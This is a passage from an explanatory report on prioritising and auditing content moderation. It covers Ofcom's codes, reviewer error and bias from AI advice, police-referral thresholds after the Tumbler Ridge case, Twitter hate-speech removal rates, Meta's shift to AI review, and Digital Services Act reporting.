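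Severity and the number of people exposed are the top line of the priority index, but Ofcom sets no formula and leaves the balance to each service. In *Volume 2 service design and user choice*, Ofcom reasons that harm depends largely on these two factors, and warns that ranking by reach alone could miss child abuse material, threats and intimate images. The file-sharing company Mega objected that nobody can judge these factors without first reviewing the content. Ofcom replied that large platforms already judge them using signals such as view counts and the category a user selects when reporting a post.

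Under Measure C4, Ofcom asks the same services to set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation, balance the two and monitor the results. It doesn't prescribe any numbers. Twitch, a livestreaming service, told Ofcom that it aims to respond to reports about live video within ten minutes, and it did so for 76% of reports in the first half of 2024.

Accuracy is harder to track. Ofcom expects that services may recheck a sample of decisions, but when it estimates costs for small services, it assumes that they judge accuracy solely from user appeals. Appeals can leave the true error rate almost unknown, as the earlier example of 1,000 removals showed. Under C4, services also don't need separate accuracy targets for each severity level, so a service could meet its target by handling spam well while mishandling threats. An operator can fix this by setting its own target for each level.

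Measure C9 seems to reverse the order in C5. It covers *hash matching*, in which software compares images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. Services should have people review an appropriate proportion of the matches, and prioritise those most likely to be false alarms.

Both orders make sense because the platform has taken different actions before the review. A post in an ordinary queue may still be up, so the harm comes from leaving a violation visible. If the service has already blocked a matched image, a review helps only if the match is wrong. If reviewers checked 1,000 matches that were each 99.9% certain, they would expect to overturn one, compared with 300 if each match were 70% certain. A wrong match can cause severe harm because UK law has required user-to-user services to report this material to the National Crime Agency since 7 April 2026, according to Ofcom's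 timeline for the Act.

The priority index covers both cases if it uses the chance that the current action is wrong instead of the chance of violation, and defines severity as the harm of that mistake. C9's order would be dangerous on a service that left matched images up until a person checked them, because the clearest abuse would stay up longest.

### Items that never reach the top

Under a strict ranking, nobody reviews item A as long as posts scoring above 90 keep arriving. Its score also falls as it waits, because most of its views have already happened. One unreviewed insult may not matter much, but users soon learn which rules nobody enforces. The bottom of the list also contains severe posts that the model has misjudged, such as the parking message if the model rates it harmless.

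A platform can reserve some review time for posts ranked too low for reviewers to reach. If it has 1,000 minutes of review an hour, it might spend 50 on a random selection of these posts. It loses fairly little by doing so, because the reviews it gives up are those of the lowest-ranked posts that reviewers would otherwise have reached. If the platform records each post's chance of selection, it can also use the results to estimate how much harm the ranking misses.

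Deadlines are another remedy. One large gaming service told Ofcom that it aims to respond within three hours to high-priority content and within 24 hours to user reports and appeals. But when more work arrives than reviewers can handle, they either miss deadlines or rush, and several companies and rights groups warned Ofcom that time targets could lead to wrongful removals. The platform should decide in advance what to do when time runs out, for example by taking whichever automatic action has the least expected harm.

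### Floods of reports

User reports help find posts that a model missed, but most don't lead to action. Reddit acted on 6.27% of 31.3 million user reports in 2021, according to figures cited by Ofcom. The rest were duplicates, concerned content Reddit had already dealt with, or didn't involve a violation.

Coordinated reports can push a harmless post to the top of the review queue. Suppose a post has a 0.1% chance of breaking the policy, and users are three times as likely to report a violation as an acceptable post. If the system treats ten reports as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the chance rises to 98%. If ten friends agreed to report someone they dislike, their reports together provide no more evidence than one report, and the chance should be about 0.3%.

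Duplicate jobs also waste reviewers' time. Makhijani and colleagues note that two users who flag the same post at different times can create separate review jobs. A platform should merge these jobs and give more weight to reports from users whose past reports proved correct.

Real events can also flood the review queue. Under Measure C6 of Ofcom's code, services should plan their staffing for such surges and for the languages of their UK users. Under C15, higher-risk services should prepare a crisis protocol, with warning signs to monitor and a response team ready to deploy. Facebook's simulator can help with this planning. Makhijani and colleagues describe adding the equivalent of 200 hours of artificial jobs to a queue to see how waiting times would change.

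### Wrong forecasts and limits on spread

The index also relies on a forecast of views, which can be far off. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) argues that standard scheduling methods don't fit moderation because they assume a known cost of waiting, while a post's cost depends on views it hasn't yet received. Some forecast errors are harmless because they don't change the order. Item B, with a forecast of 1,000 views, would stay ahead of C unless it got fewer than 100. It is more dangerous to forecast 50 views for a severe post that then gets a million. Recalculating priorities every few minutes catches some of these posts, but only after they have started to spread.

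Limiting a post's spread while it waits for review makes the forecast less important and protects people even if no reviewer is free. If the platform stops recommending B and its expected views fall from 1,000 to 50, the expected harm from leaving it up falls from 5,000 to 250. Limiting spread doesn't help with the parking message, which the platform would have to withhold altogether.

The restriction also lowers B's priority to 125, below C's 250, so B may now wait indefinitely, although there is a 90% chance that its author did nothing wrong. The platform should therefore add the expected harm of the restriction to B's priority and set a time for the restriction to expire, so that the author of a harmless post regains their audience even if no one reviews the post.

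## Making human review correct the errors sent to it

Sending the right post to a reviewer in time prevents no harm if the reviewer repeats the model's mistake. In the earlier example, about 20 of 1,000 posts like X are severe violations that the model would leave up. Missing all 20 counts as a loss of 10,000, at 500 each, and reviewing the 1,000 posts counts as a loss of 2,000 in reviewer time. The table assumes that reviewers never remove a harmless post.

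| Share of severe violations that reviewers miss | Caught, of 20 | Cost of reviews and remaining misses | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 25% | 15 | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| 50% | 10 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 4 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 11,000 | −1,000 |

Wrongful removals reduce the saving further. If reviewers removed 10% of the 980 harmless posts, and each wrongful removal caused 20 units of harm, they would add another 1,960 units.

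The saving from human review depends on how often reviewers miss the violations that the model missed, and this rate can be much higher than their overall miss rate. Suppose a platform receives 100 severe threats, of which the model catches 80. Reviewers who saw all 100 would recognise 78 of those 80, but only 6 of the 20 that the model missed. Their overall miss rate is 16%, which is better than the model's 20%. An operator who relied on that figure would expect review to save 6,400. But reviewers miss 70% of the threats that the model missed, so the real saving is 1,000. Both the model and the reviewers can easily miss a threat without violent words, like the parking message.

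### Showing reviewers the model's verdict

Reviewers may also repeat a model's mistake because they have seen it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested how AI advice affects people who report illegal posts under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to explain why a post is illegal. The 450 participants were ordinary internet users in Germany, not trained reviewers. Each looked through 12 posts, two of which broke German law on banned symbols, incitement to crime, hate speech or drug sales. To report a post, they chose a legal provision and an action, and gave their reasons.

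A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. The AI advice was right about one illegal post and deliberately wrong about the other, in one of three ways:

- A *near miss* favoured a similar but incorrect provision, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech.
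- An *overbreadth* error favoured a related provision that was too broad, which might encourage people to remove too much.
- An *out-of-scope* error favoured a legally irrelevant provision, which could send the report to the wrong place.

When the AI was wrong, 74% of participants who saw arguments for and against chose the right provision, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion. Near misses misled participants the most, and the arguments helped most with them. Out-of-scope errors misled participants the least, presumably because people could see that the provision didn't fit.

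When the AI was right, people chose correctly 86.7% of the time with the single suggestion and 82.0% with arguments for and against, though that gap could be chance. The single suggestion was also faster, with a median of 204 seconds per decision against 236. Taken at face value, these figures mean that arguments for and against produce more correct choices overall once the AI is wrong about more than 14% of posts. A review queue may well exceed that rate, since platforms often send reviewers the posts that are hardest for the model to classify.

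The arguments did not improve participants' written reasons, which were no better than those of people without AI help. The arguments also didn't reduce over-removal. After an overbreadth error, 91.7% of participants who saw the arguments chose a severe action, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost no one in either group chose the "out of scope" option after an out-of-scope error, so the experiment couldn't show whether the arguments help with such errors. The main accuracy comparison leaves out the group without AI help, so it doesn't show that AI advice improves accuracy over no advice.

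Platforms can also point reviewers to evidence without giving a verdict. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google pilot in which a language model highlighted passages that might break a policy. Reviewers' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Thomas and colleagues warn that such help can still bias people towards the model. A highlight may also draw attention away from the rest of a post, where the real threat might be.

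For severe categories, reviewers should probably record their own judgment before they see the model's. If the two differ and the model is confident, the platform can ask more people and let the majority decide, as Thomas and colleagues suggest. A platform that mainly wants to prevent misses can limit these extra checks to posts that the first reviewer cleared. But these checks can't find errors that the reviewer and the model share.

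### Whose judgment counts as correct

A disagreement between a reviewer and a model doesn't show which of them is wrong. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared judgments on ten comments posted on AOL, a US news portal. AOL's AI system had either published each comment or held it for approval, and a professional moderator had then made the final decision. In a later survey, 863 registered users said whether they would leave each comment up.

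The AI published seven of the ten comments, and the professionals approved five. They agreed on six, a kappa of only 0.2. They disagreed on both hate-speech comments, one sexually explicit comment and one that exposed someone's private information (*doxxing*). Users chose to leave comments up 66% of the time. They agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the professionals 54%.

An auditor who treated the users' majority vote as correct would count six errors by the professionals and four by the AI. Treating the professionals' decisions as correct would also give the AI four errors, but not the same four. None of these figures is a reliable error rate, because there were only ten comments and one professional decision on each. Users also saw the comments without the surrounding thread.

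In 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, the users conceded that it was uncivil but thought it wasn't bad enough to remove. A review form should therefore ask separately whether a post breaks a rule, how severe it is and what the platform should do, so that an auditor can tell whether a reviewer missed a threat or recognised it but disagreed about the penalty.

Users' tolerance of a comment can also be a poor standard for judging its harm to someone else. A professional had blocked one of the doxxing comments, but 78% of users would have left it up.

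### Auditing the reviewers

An auditor can measure reviewers' errors by planting posts with known labels in the ordinary queue. The planted posts should include severe violations that the model once wrongly approved, because easy cases are a poor test of whether reviewers can correct the model. If reviewers normally see the model's verdict, some planted posts should carry a correct verdict, some a wrong one and some none. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of planted threats that carry no verdict and 45% of those wrongly marked "acceptable". Showing the wrong verdict then cuts the saving in the opening example from 6,000 to 3,500.

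Planted posts can rarely establish how good one reviewer is. If a reviewer misses one planted threat out of ten, the 95% interval for their true miss rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. A reviewer would have to catch 59 planted threats without a miss to show that their rate is below 5%. In the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, annotators had to find four known violations in each batch, but someone who misses a fifth of violations would pass that test 41% of the time. It is usually better to pool results across reviewers to estimate the team's miss rate, and to use individual mistakes for training.

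Planted posts become dated, so the auditor also needs a random sample of recently closed cases, including those reviewers cleared. A second reviewer judges each case without seeing the first decision, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreements. The senior reviewer should also check some cases where the two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

High agreement between reviewers can mean little when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers judge 1,000 posts and each flags 10 as threats, but only five posts are flagged by both. They agree on 99% of the posts overall, but disagree on 10 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa reflects this disagreement better because it corrects for agreement expected by chance, and here it is 0.49.

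Agreement statistics can also help locate a bad rule. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) illustrates this with synthetic data in which three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products. Among the questions reported, Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for the clearest question, 0.09 for the worst and 0.48 overall. A moderation team with these results would rewrite the worst question before retraining its reviewers.

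The same paper recommends a chi-square test to check whether the answers to each question are related to the final decision. To compare error rates between teams, it suggests a t-test for two teams and analysis of variance for more. With thousands of cases, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the auditor should also report its size. The paper's data are synthetic, so it demonstrates the methods but provides no evidence about real reviewers.

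Yang and colleagues also consider reviewers who can see an earlier reviewer's decision. The best way to test the effect of seeing it is to show the decision to a random half of reviewers and hide it from the rest. An auditor who can't run an experiment can apply *difference-in-differences* to past data instead. Suppose one team starts seeing earlier decisions in March, and its miss rate rises from 20% to 28%. Over the same months, the rate for a team that never sees them rises from 18% to 21%. The estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points, if the two teams' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimate is wrong if the first team also received harder posts in March.

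### Second opinions, expertise and time

A platform that wants a second opinion before a drastic action must decide what to do when the reviewers disagree. Suppose each reviewer approves a police report for 70% of genuine threats and 10% of harmless posts, and reviewers' errors are independent.

| Rule for reporting to the police | Genuine threats reported | Harmless posts reported |
|---|---|---|
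| One reviewer decides | 70% | 10% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 49% | 1% |
| Either reviewer can approve | 91% | 19% |
| Two of three must approve | 78% | 3% |

Requiring both reviewers to approve greatly reduces false reports but misses half of the genuine threats. The majority rule produces fewer false reports and misses fewer genuine threats than a single reviewer, but costs three times as much. The gains will be smaller in practice if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, or if the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision.

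Reviewers also need to understand what they are reading. Thomas and colleagues note that decisions can depend on knowing a region's languages, cultures and memes. A reviewer who relies on machine translation and the model's verdict adds little independent judgment. Suppose a general team misses 40% of severe threats in Tamil and Tamil speakers miss 10%. For the 1,000 posts in the opening example, the Tamil speakers would save 7,000 instead of 4,000, so they would be worth hiring even if each review cost 4 instead of 2. The same comparison can show whether threats or child-safety cases need specialists.

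Time limits are harder to set because the best limit depends on the queue. Suppose a one-minute review catches half of the severe violations and a two-minute review catches 80%. If reviewers can reach every post, the longer review is better. In an overloaded queue of equally risky posts, reviewers catch more by spending one minute on each of two posts than two minutes on one. Rushing may cause more wrongful removals, so reports to police and account bans should be exempt from limits that suit ordinary posts.

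### Protecting reviewers from distressing material

Reading abuse all day can harm reviewers, and one proposed remedy is to soften what they see. In *HateBuffer*, Park and colleagues (2025) had 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated before, judge 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group of 20 read the original text. The other groups saw comments with the target hidden, the offensive words paraphrased, or both, and could choose to reveal the originals.

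Softening the text made the hateful comments seem milder. People who read the original text rated their severity 3.94 out of 5 on average, while the other three groups gave averages between 3.56 and 3.66. But all four groups felt significantly worse and more tired afterwards, with no significant difference between them, although 75% of the paraphrasing group thought the feature had protected them.

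Paraphrasing also increased the time people took on the 100 comments from 18 minutes to 26. At that pace, a team would get through about 31% fewer comments. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra time and the effort of guessing the original words may explain why fatigue didn't fall. The session was also short compared with a moderator's working day, so it may have been too short to show benefits that build up slowly.

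Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups, but with 20 people in each, the experiment could have missed a large effect. Recall was 62% for people shown the original text and 71% for people who could choose to reveal it. The uncertainty range for that nine-point difference runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 26. In interviews, some participants who couldn't reveal the original words said, after seeing the slurs, that they would have deleted comments they had kept.

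A platform that softens text should therefore require reviewers to read the original before they grade severity. Otherwise, the paraphrase could lead them to grade a threat a level too low. The case for softening images is somewhat stronger. Park and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reducing or blurring images eased moderators' distress, and one in which blurred or greyscale video left their accuracy about the same.

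### Deciding whether to call the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user but did not alert the police. According to O'Leary, human reviewers had to decide both whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to refer the account to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) quotes the company's standard for a referral as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

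The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but discovered a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. A rule requiring all three would miss many real plans. If 60% of people planning an attack mentioned each one, independently of the others, only 22% would mention all three. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then send the most worrying cases for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

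In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months" earlier. OpenAI didn't answer Global News's questions about exactly when the changes took effect. If the new criteria came before the shooting, checking recent bans against them might have brought this account up again. Any operator that lowers its referral threshold should re-review the cases it recently decided not to refer.

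The right threshold depends heavily on the harm assigned to each mistake. If a platform will ban the account anyway, it should call the police when the probability of a real plan exceeds

w / (w + m)

where w is the extra harm of wrongly reporting someone and m is the harm of failing to report a real plan. In the earlier cost matrix, wrongly reporting the author of a level 2 post adds 45, and banning a level 4 poster without a police report costs 20. The threshold is then 69%. If m is 1,000 because the attack could kill several people, the threshold falls to about 4%, and some 22 of every 23 people reported at that borderline would not be planning violence.

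Jung (2026), a lawyer writing about the lawsuits in a column for the South Korean outlet iNews24, points out that nobody has yet established how specific the conversations were or who decided against a referral. He adds that the conversations falling below the company's own threshold doesn't settle whether it had a legal duty to report them. He recommends setting the criteria and naming the decision-maker in advance, and keeping an unalterable record of each decision.

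After meeting OpenAI, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake" (BetaKit, *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Geist favours more transparency rather than more police reporting. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

So far OpenAI has disclosed that it made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it gave no baseline for comparison. The number could reflect a sensible threshold, too many referrals or too few. To find out, an auditor would need to know what the police found in those cases and to re-examine a random sample of the escalated cases that OpenAI decided not to refer.

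## How far platforms' moderation responds to severity

If a platform concentrated on the errors that do the most harm, it would remove dangerous posts more often than mild ones. Outsiders can rarely check this because they can't see what a platform has removed. Tonneau and colleagues did so for Twitter, using a copy of the 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. Annotators labelled a sample of 540,000, and five months later the researchers checked which ones had disappeared.

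### A day of hate speech on Twitter

The main sample contained 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages. The researchers drew a second sample of 15,000 per language, favouring tweets that had many likes, replies and shares in their first ten minutes. They drew similar samples for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Annotators followed Twitter's policy at the time, which defined hate speech as attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender. They marked a hateful tweet as violent if it contained threats or called for physical harm or extermination.

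On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, including the 0.025% that were violent. That amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day, of which 11,000 were violent. Someone who read 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one about every two days and a violent one about every three weeks.

About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. The other removals can't all be attributed to Twitter, because its data didn't show whether the platform or the author had deleted a tweet. Only 8.6% of hateful tweets disappeared because Twitter had suspended the account. It suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted hate in the sample and 8.2% of those who hadn't.

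| Type of tweet | Number in random sample | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Violent hate | 60 | 20.0% |
| Other hate | 646 | 20.4% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50.0% |
| Scams | 147 | 56.5% |

After adjusting for language and features of the tweet and its author, Tonneau and colleagues found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones.

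The evidence that Twitter cared more about pornography than about calls for violence is weaker than the averages suggest. Turkish and Arabic tweets account for 504 of the 635 adult tweets that disappeared. In the other six languages, 24% of adult tweets disappeared, compared with 19% of hateful ones. In the four-country samples, adult tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones, but scams were still more likely to, by 26 percentage points.

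Twitter didn't seem to prioritise hateful tweets with a large audience either. In the language samples, popular tweets were generally slightly more likely to disappear than unpopular ones, but among hateful tweets the pattern was reversed. The reversal was weaker in the country samples and could be due to chance. Obvious cases disappeared about as often as doubtful ones, at 20.4% for tweets that all three annotators called hateful and 21.3% for those that only one did.

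### What 60 violent tweets can show

The 20% removal rate for violent hate comes from 12 tweets out of 60, so the true rate could be from about 12% to 32%. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that their comparison of violent and other hate could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more. If Twitter had removed 30% of violent hate and 20% of other hate, a study of this size would have missed the difference more than half the time. To detect a five-point gap reliably, the researchers would have needed over two million random tweets instead of 240,000.

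The study is therefore weak evidence that Twitter ignored severity, and the paper describes the result as an absence of detectable prioritisation. There is strong evidence in the same data that Twitter left most violent hate online, since a sample with only 12 removals out of 60 would be extremely unlikely if the platform had removed even half of it.

Twitter might have acted on violent tweets in ways the study couldn't detect. The researchers' copy of the full day's tweets lacks anything Twitter removed within about ten minutes of posting. They searched it for nine phrases that explicitly called for killing a group and found five tweets that really meant it. Twitter's filters therefore missed some of these tweets, but we don't know how many they caught. Twitter could also have demoted violent tweets without deleting them. Violent tweets didn't receive significantly less engagement than others,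 but the engagement data cover only the first ten minutes, so Twitter could have demoted them later.

Twitter has also changed a great deal since the day studied. Elon Musk bought the company about five weeks later, and the new management cut moderation staff and relaxed enforcement. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low removal rate mainly to the old team, which had about a month to act on the tweets before the sale. Twitter's later decision to reinstate suspended accounts didn't affect the result, since none of the hateful tweets came from those accounts. Removal rates were low at other times too. The researchers cite an earlier study in which Twitter had removed 3.6% of English hate speech after a month, and leaked documents that put Facebook's rate at about 5% in 2021. But none of these figures show how X, as Twitter is now called, treats threats in 2026.

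### Poor classifiers can still rank tweets well

Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether Twitter could have done better with the available technology by running public hate-speech classifiers and GPT-5.1 on the labelled tweets. No classifier achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate but wrongly flagged many more acceptable tweets. Newer models may do better, but this was a harder test than most benchmarks because the tweets were a random sample of real traffic.

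The best classifiers were much more useful for ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At the average prevalence, 100,000 tweets would include 290 hateful ones, and about 145 of those would be among the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets. If Twitter deleted all 3,200, it would remove 21 acceptable tweets for every hateful one. But a reviewer reading them would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 in a random sample.

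The researchers simulated a platform where people review tweets in this order:

priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

Early engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares a tweet gets in its first ten minutes. The researchers used it as a proxy for exposure and calculated the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to the ones reviewers would reach. Three people check each tweet, and each person checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, so each moderator adds capacity for about 267 tweets a day.

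Review by as many moderators as X reported in 2023 would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across the six languages with staffing figures. English, French and German users would have benefited noticeably, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users would have had almost no protection. Twitter probably had more moderators in 2022, before the layoffs.

The table shows what it would cost to prevent 80% of exposure. Percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

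| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators, all eight languages | Cost, all eight languages | Cost, English only | Cost, German only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 1.3% | $20.7 million |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 0.4% | $6.9 million |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 0.2% | $3.4 million |

These costs cover only wages, at $20 an hour for English and less where living costs are lower. Tonneau and colleagues call the cost in the first row affordable because the UK can fine a platform up to 10% of its global turnover, and German law at the time allowed fines of up to €50 million. The 7.9% is above the EU's maximum fine of 6%, although much of that money would go on languages that few people in the EU speak. A company is also likely to compare the cost with the fine it expects rather than the maximum. In December 2025, the EU issued its first fine under the Digital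 Services Act, fining X €120 million for breaching transparency rules.

The simulation overstates how effective review would be. It assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet, so going from three reviewers to one cuts the cost by two thirds without adding any mistakes. It also ranks tweets by their first ten minutes of engagement and then counts that same engagement as prevented. A real platform that waited ten minutes could prevent only later engagement, which is harder to predict.

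For severe threats, the bigger problem is that the priority formula ignores severity. About two thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes. Since log(1) is zero, all of them get a priority of zero, however violent they are, and the parking message would be at the bottom of the queue.

Ranking tweets for review by engagement is cheap because 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement. Having people review 80% of all hateful tweets, whatever their audience, would cost 16.6% of revenue. The simulation is therefore good evidence that Twitter could have afforded to shrink the audience for hate, but not that it could have found most of the threats. To do both, a platform would need to include harm to the target in its formula, as in the priority index described earlier.

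### Meta's move to AI review

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that AI should rank posts for people to decide on, but Meta is giving AI more of the decisions. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages.

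By June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, suggests a broader plan.

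Meta defends the change by saying that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people and finds 10% more violations. The Decoder reported both figures in June. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta gave the Guardian the same figures in November as the results of its "latest tests".

The Meta employees who spoke to the Guardian described the change as a mess. Harrison Dupré reports that they complained that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts it should leave up. Some moderation teams are down to half or two thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee said even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help. An insider cited by The Decoder said there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

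The employees see many failures but can't say how common they are. Meta's figures come from its own tests, and in its statement Meta didn't define a mistake, describe the sample or break down the results by language. Both accounts could be true, because the AI could be better than people on average and still be worse in some languages or at the most serious decisions. The numbers below are invented to match Meta's percentages.

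| | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mild violations found | 950 | 1,060 |
| Severe violations found, of 60 | 50 | 40 |
| **All violations found** | **1,000** | **1,100** |
| Harmless posts removed, no ban | 98 | 77 |
| Harmless posts removed and author banned | 2 | 10 |
| **All mistaken removals** | **100** | **87** |

Under the harm weights in the earlier matrix, the AI avoids 152 units of harm compared with the reviewers by catching more of the mild violations and wrongly removing fewer posts. But it adds 1,160 units by missing ten additional severe violations and banning eight additional innocent people. Other counts that fit the same percentages would make the AI much safer than the reviewers.

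To find out which is closer to the truth, an auditor would need a random sample of posts that both the AI and human reviewers had judged. People who didn't know either verdict would relabel the posts. For each severity level and language, Meta would have to publish how many posts the sample contained, how many violations the AI and the reviewers each missed, and what action followed each false alarm. Severe posts are so rare that the sample would have to include extra posts with high risk scores, weighted as described earlier.

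The auditor would also need to know which reviewers the AI was compared with, because a hurried contractor is easier to outperform than a specialist with time to read the whole thread. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta states that it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only when it consistently outperforms current methods. It also matters who labelled the test posts. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so they may make the same mistakes as those reviewers. If similar reviewers also labelled the test posts, the test would count those shared mistakes as correct decisions.

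Settling the employees' complaint about corrections would take figures that accuracy tests can't provide, such as how long wrongly banned users wait to get their accounts back and how many of their appeals a person decides.

### What platforms have to publish

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires providers to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Providers must also report how many complaints they received, how long they typically took to decide them, and how many decisions they reversed. Article 15 doesn't require them to separate severe errors from mild ones.

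The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the Act doesn't specify which posts to test or whose labels count as correct. The paper adds that literal accuracy, the share of posts classified correctly, is unsuitable when violations are rare.

Davy, a former data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, considers the indicators published so far essentially meaningless. His *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* distinguishes counts of what a platform did, such as removals and appeals, from measures that require someone to judge whether the platform was right, such as precision and recall. Apart from the vague accuracy indicators, the Digital Services Act asks only for counts. Davy traces this to the Commission's 2020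 consultation, which asked companies what they already published voluntarily and listed much the same metrics that the law now requires.

Meta's removals for adult content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but Davy notes that successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably started to remove more harmless posts, but nobody outside the company could tell how many from these counts, since not everyone appeals.

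Meta has started publishing its precision since Davy wrote that it didn't. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in the first half of the year. The overview doesn't break these figures down by severity, so 92% could mean very few mistakes about spam and many about child abuse, or the reverse.

Meta has also described its mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content, which is compatible with one wrong removal in ten. Meta removed less than 1% of posts in the third quarter of 2025, and if a tenth of those removals were wrong, the mistakes would be less than 0.1% of all posts. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of mistakes. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false alarms. The report doesn't give the number of those affected who lost their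 accounts.

Meta publishes some figures for each policy area. The hateful conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, the amount of content Meta acted on, the share it found before users reported it, and appeals. These figures can help compare broad topics, but a single policy area can cover violations of different severity. Violence and incitement, for example, can include both a vague threat and a credible plan to kill someone.

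Platforms could report more detail, as Meta's reports under the Act already break down government requests by alleged violation and country. But regulators can't easily demand a similar breakdown of errors, because the Act sets the list of metrics. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) standardised the templates for these reports, but Davy notes that it did not change how the metrics are defined. The accuracy targets in Ofcom's code also lack a breakdown of errors.

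For the largest platforms, Davy sees more hope in the annual risk reports and in the rules giving approved researchers access to internal data. The Act's independent audits could also help. Zornetta (2026) considers them one of the Act's most significant innovations because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms publish about themselves. An auditor who can see individual decisions could produce the table of errors by level and action even if the platform never publishes one.

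The Act is stricter about complaints. Article 20 bans purely automated decisions on them and requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise those decisions. If a complaint shows that the original decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Platforms can still automate the original decision, and Article 20 doesn't specify how much of a case staff must examine. Someone who approves an AI's recommendation every ten seconds might technically comply but would correct few mistakes. A low number of reversals wouldn't reveal this, because it could also mean that the original decisions were good.

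### Positions on automation

York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation no longer expect automated moderation to be temporary, but they argue that "accountability must keep pace". They open with a leaked statistic about mistakes made by Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. Both missed content and false alarms can be severe mistakes in this area, since a false alarm may brand someone a supporter of terrorism.

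The Oversight Board is more optimistic about the technology. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists potential benefits such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, less distressing work for reviewers and better moderation in languages that older systems handled badly. The Board also warns that language models can be biased, invent facts and misread sarcasm or coded language, and it questions whether they can be trusted in a crisis. It has called for independent oversight while Meta makes the change, and for enough data to assess how well the systems perform.

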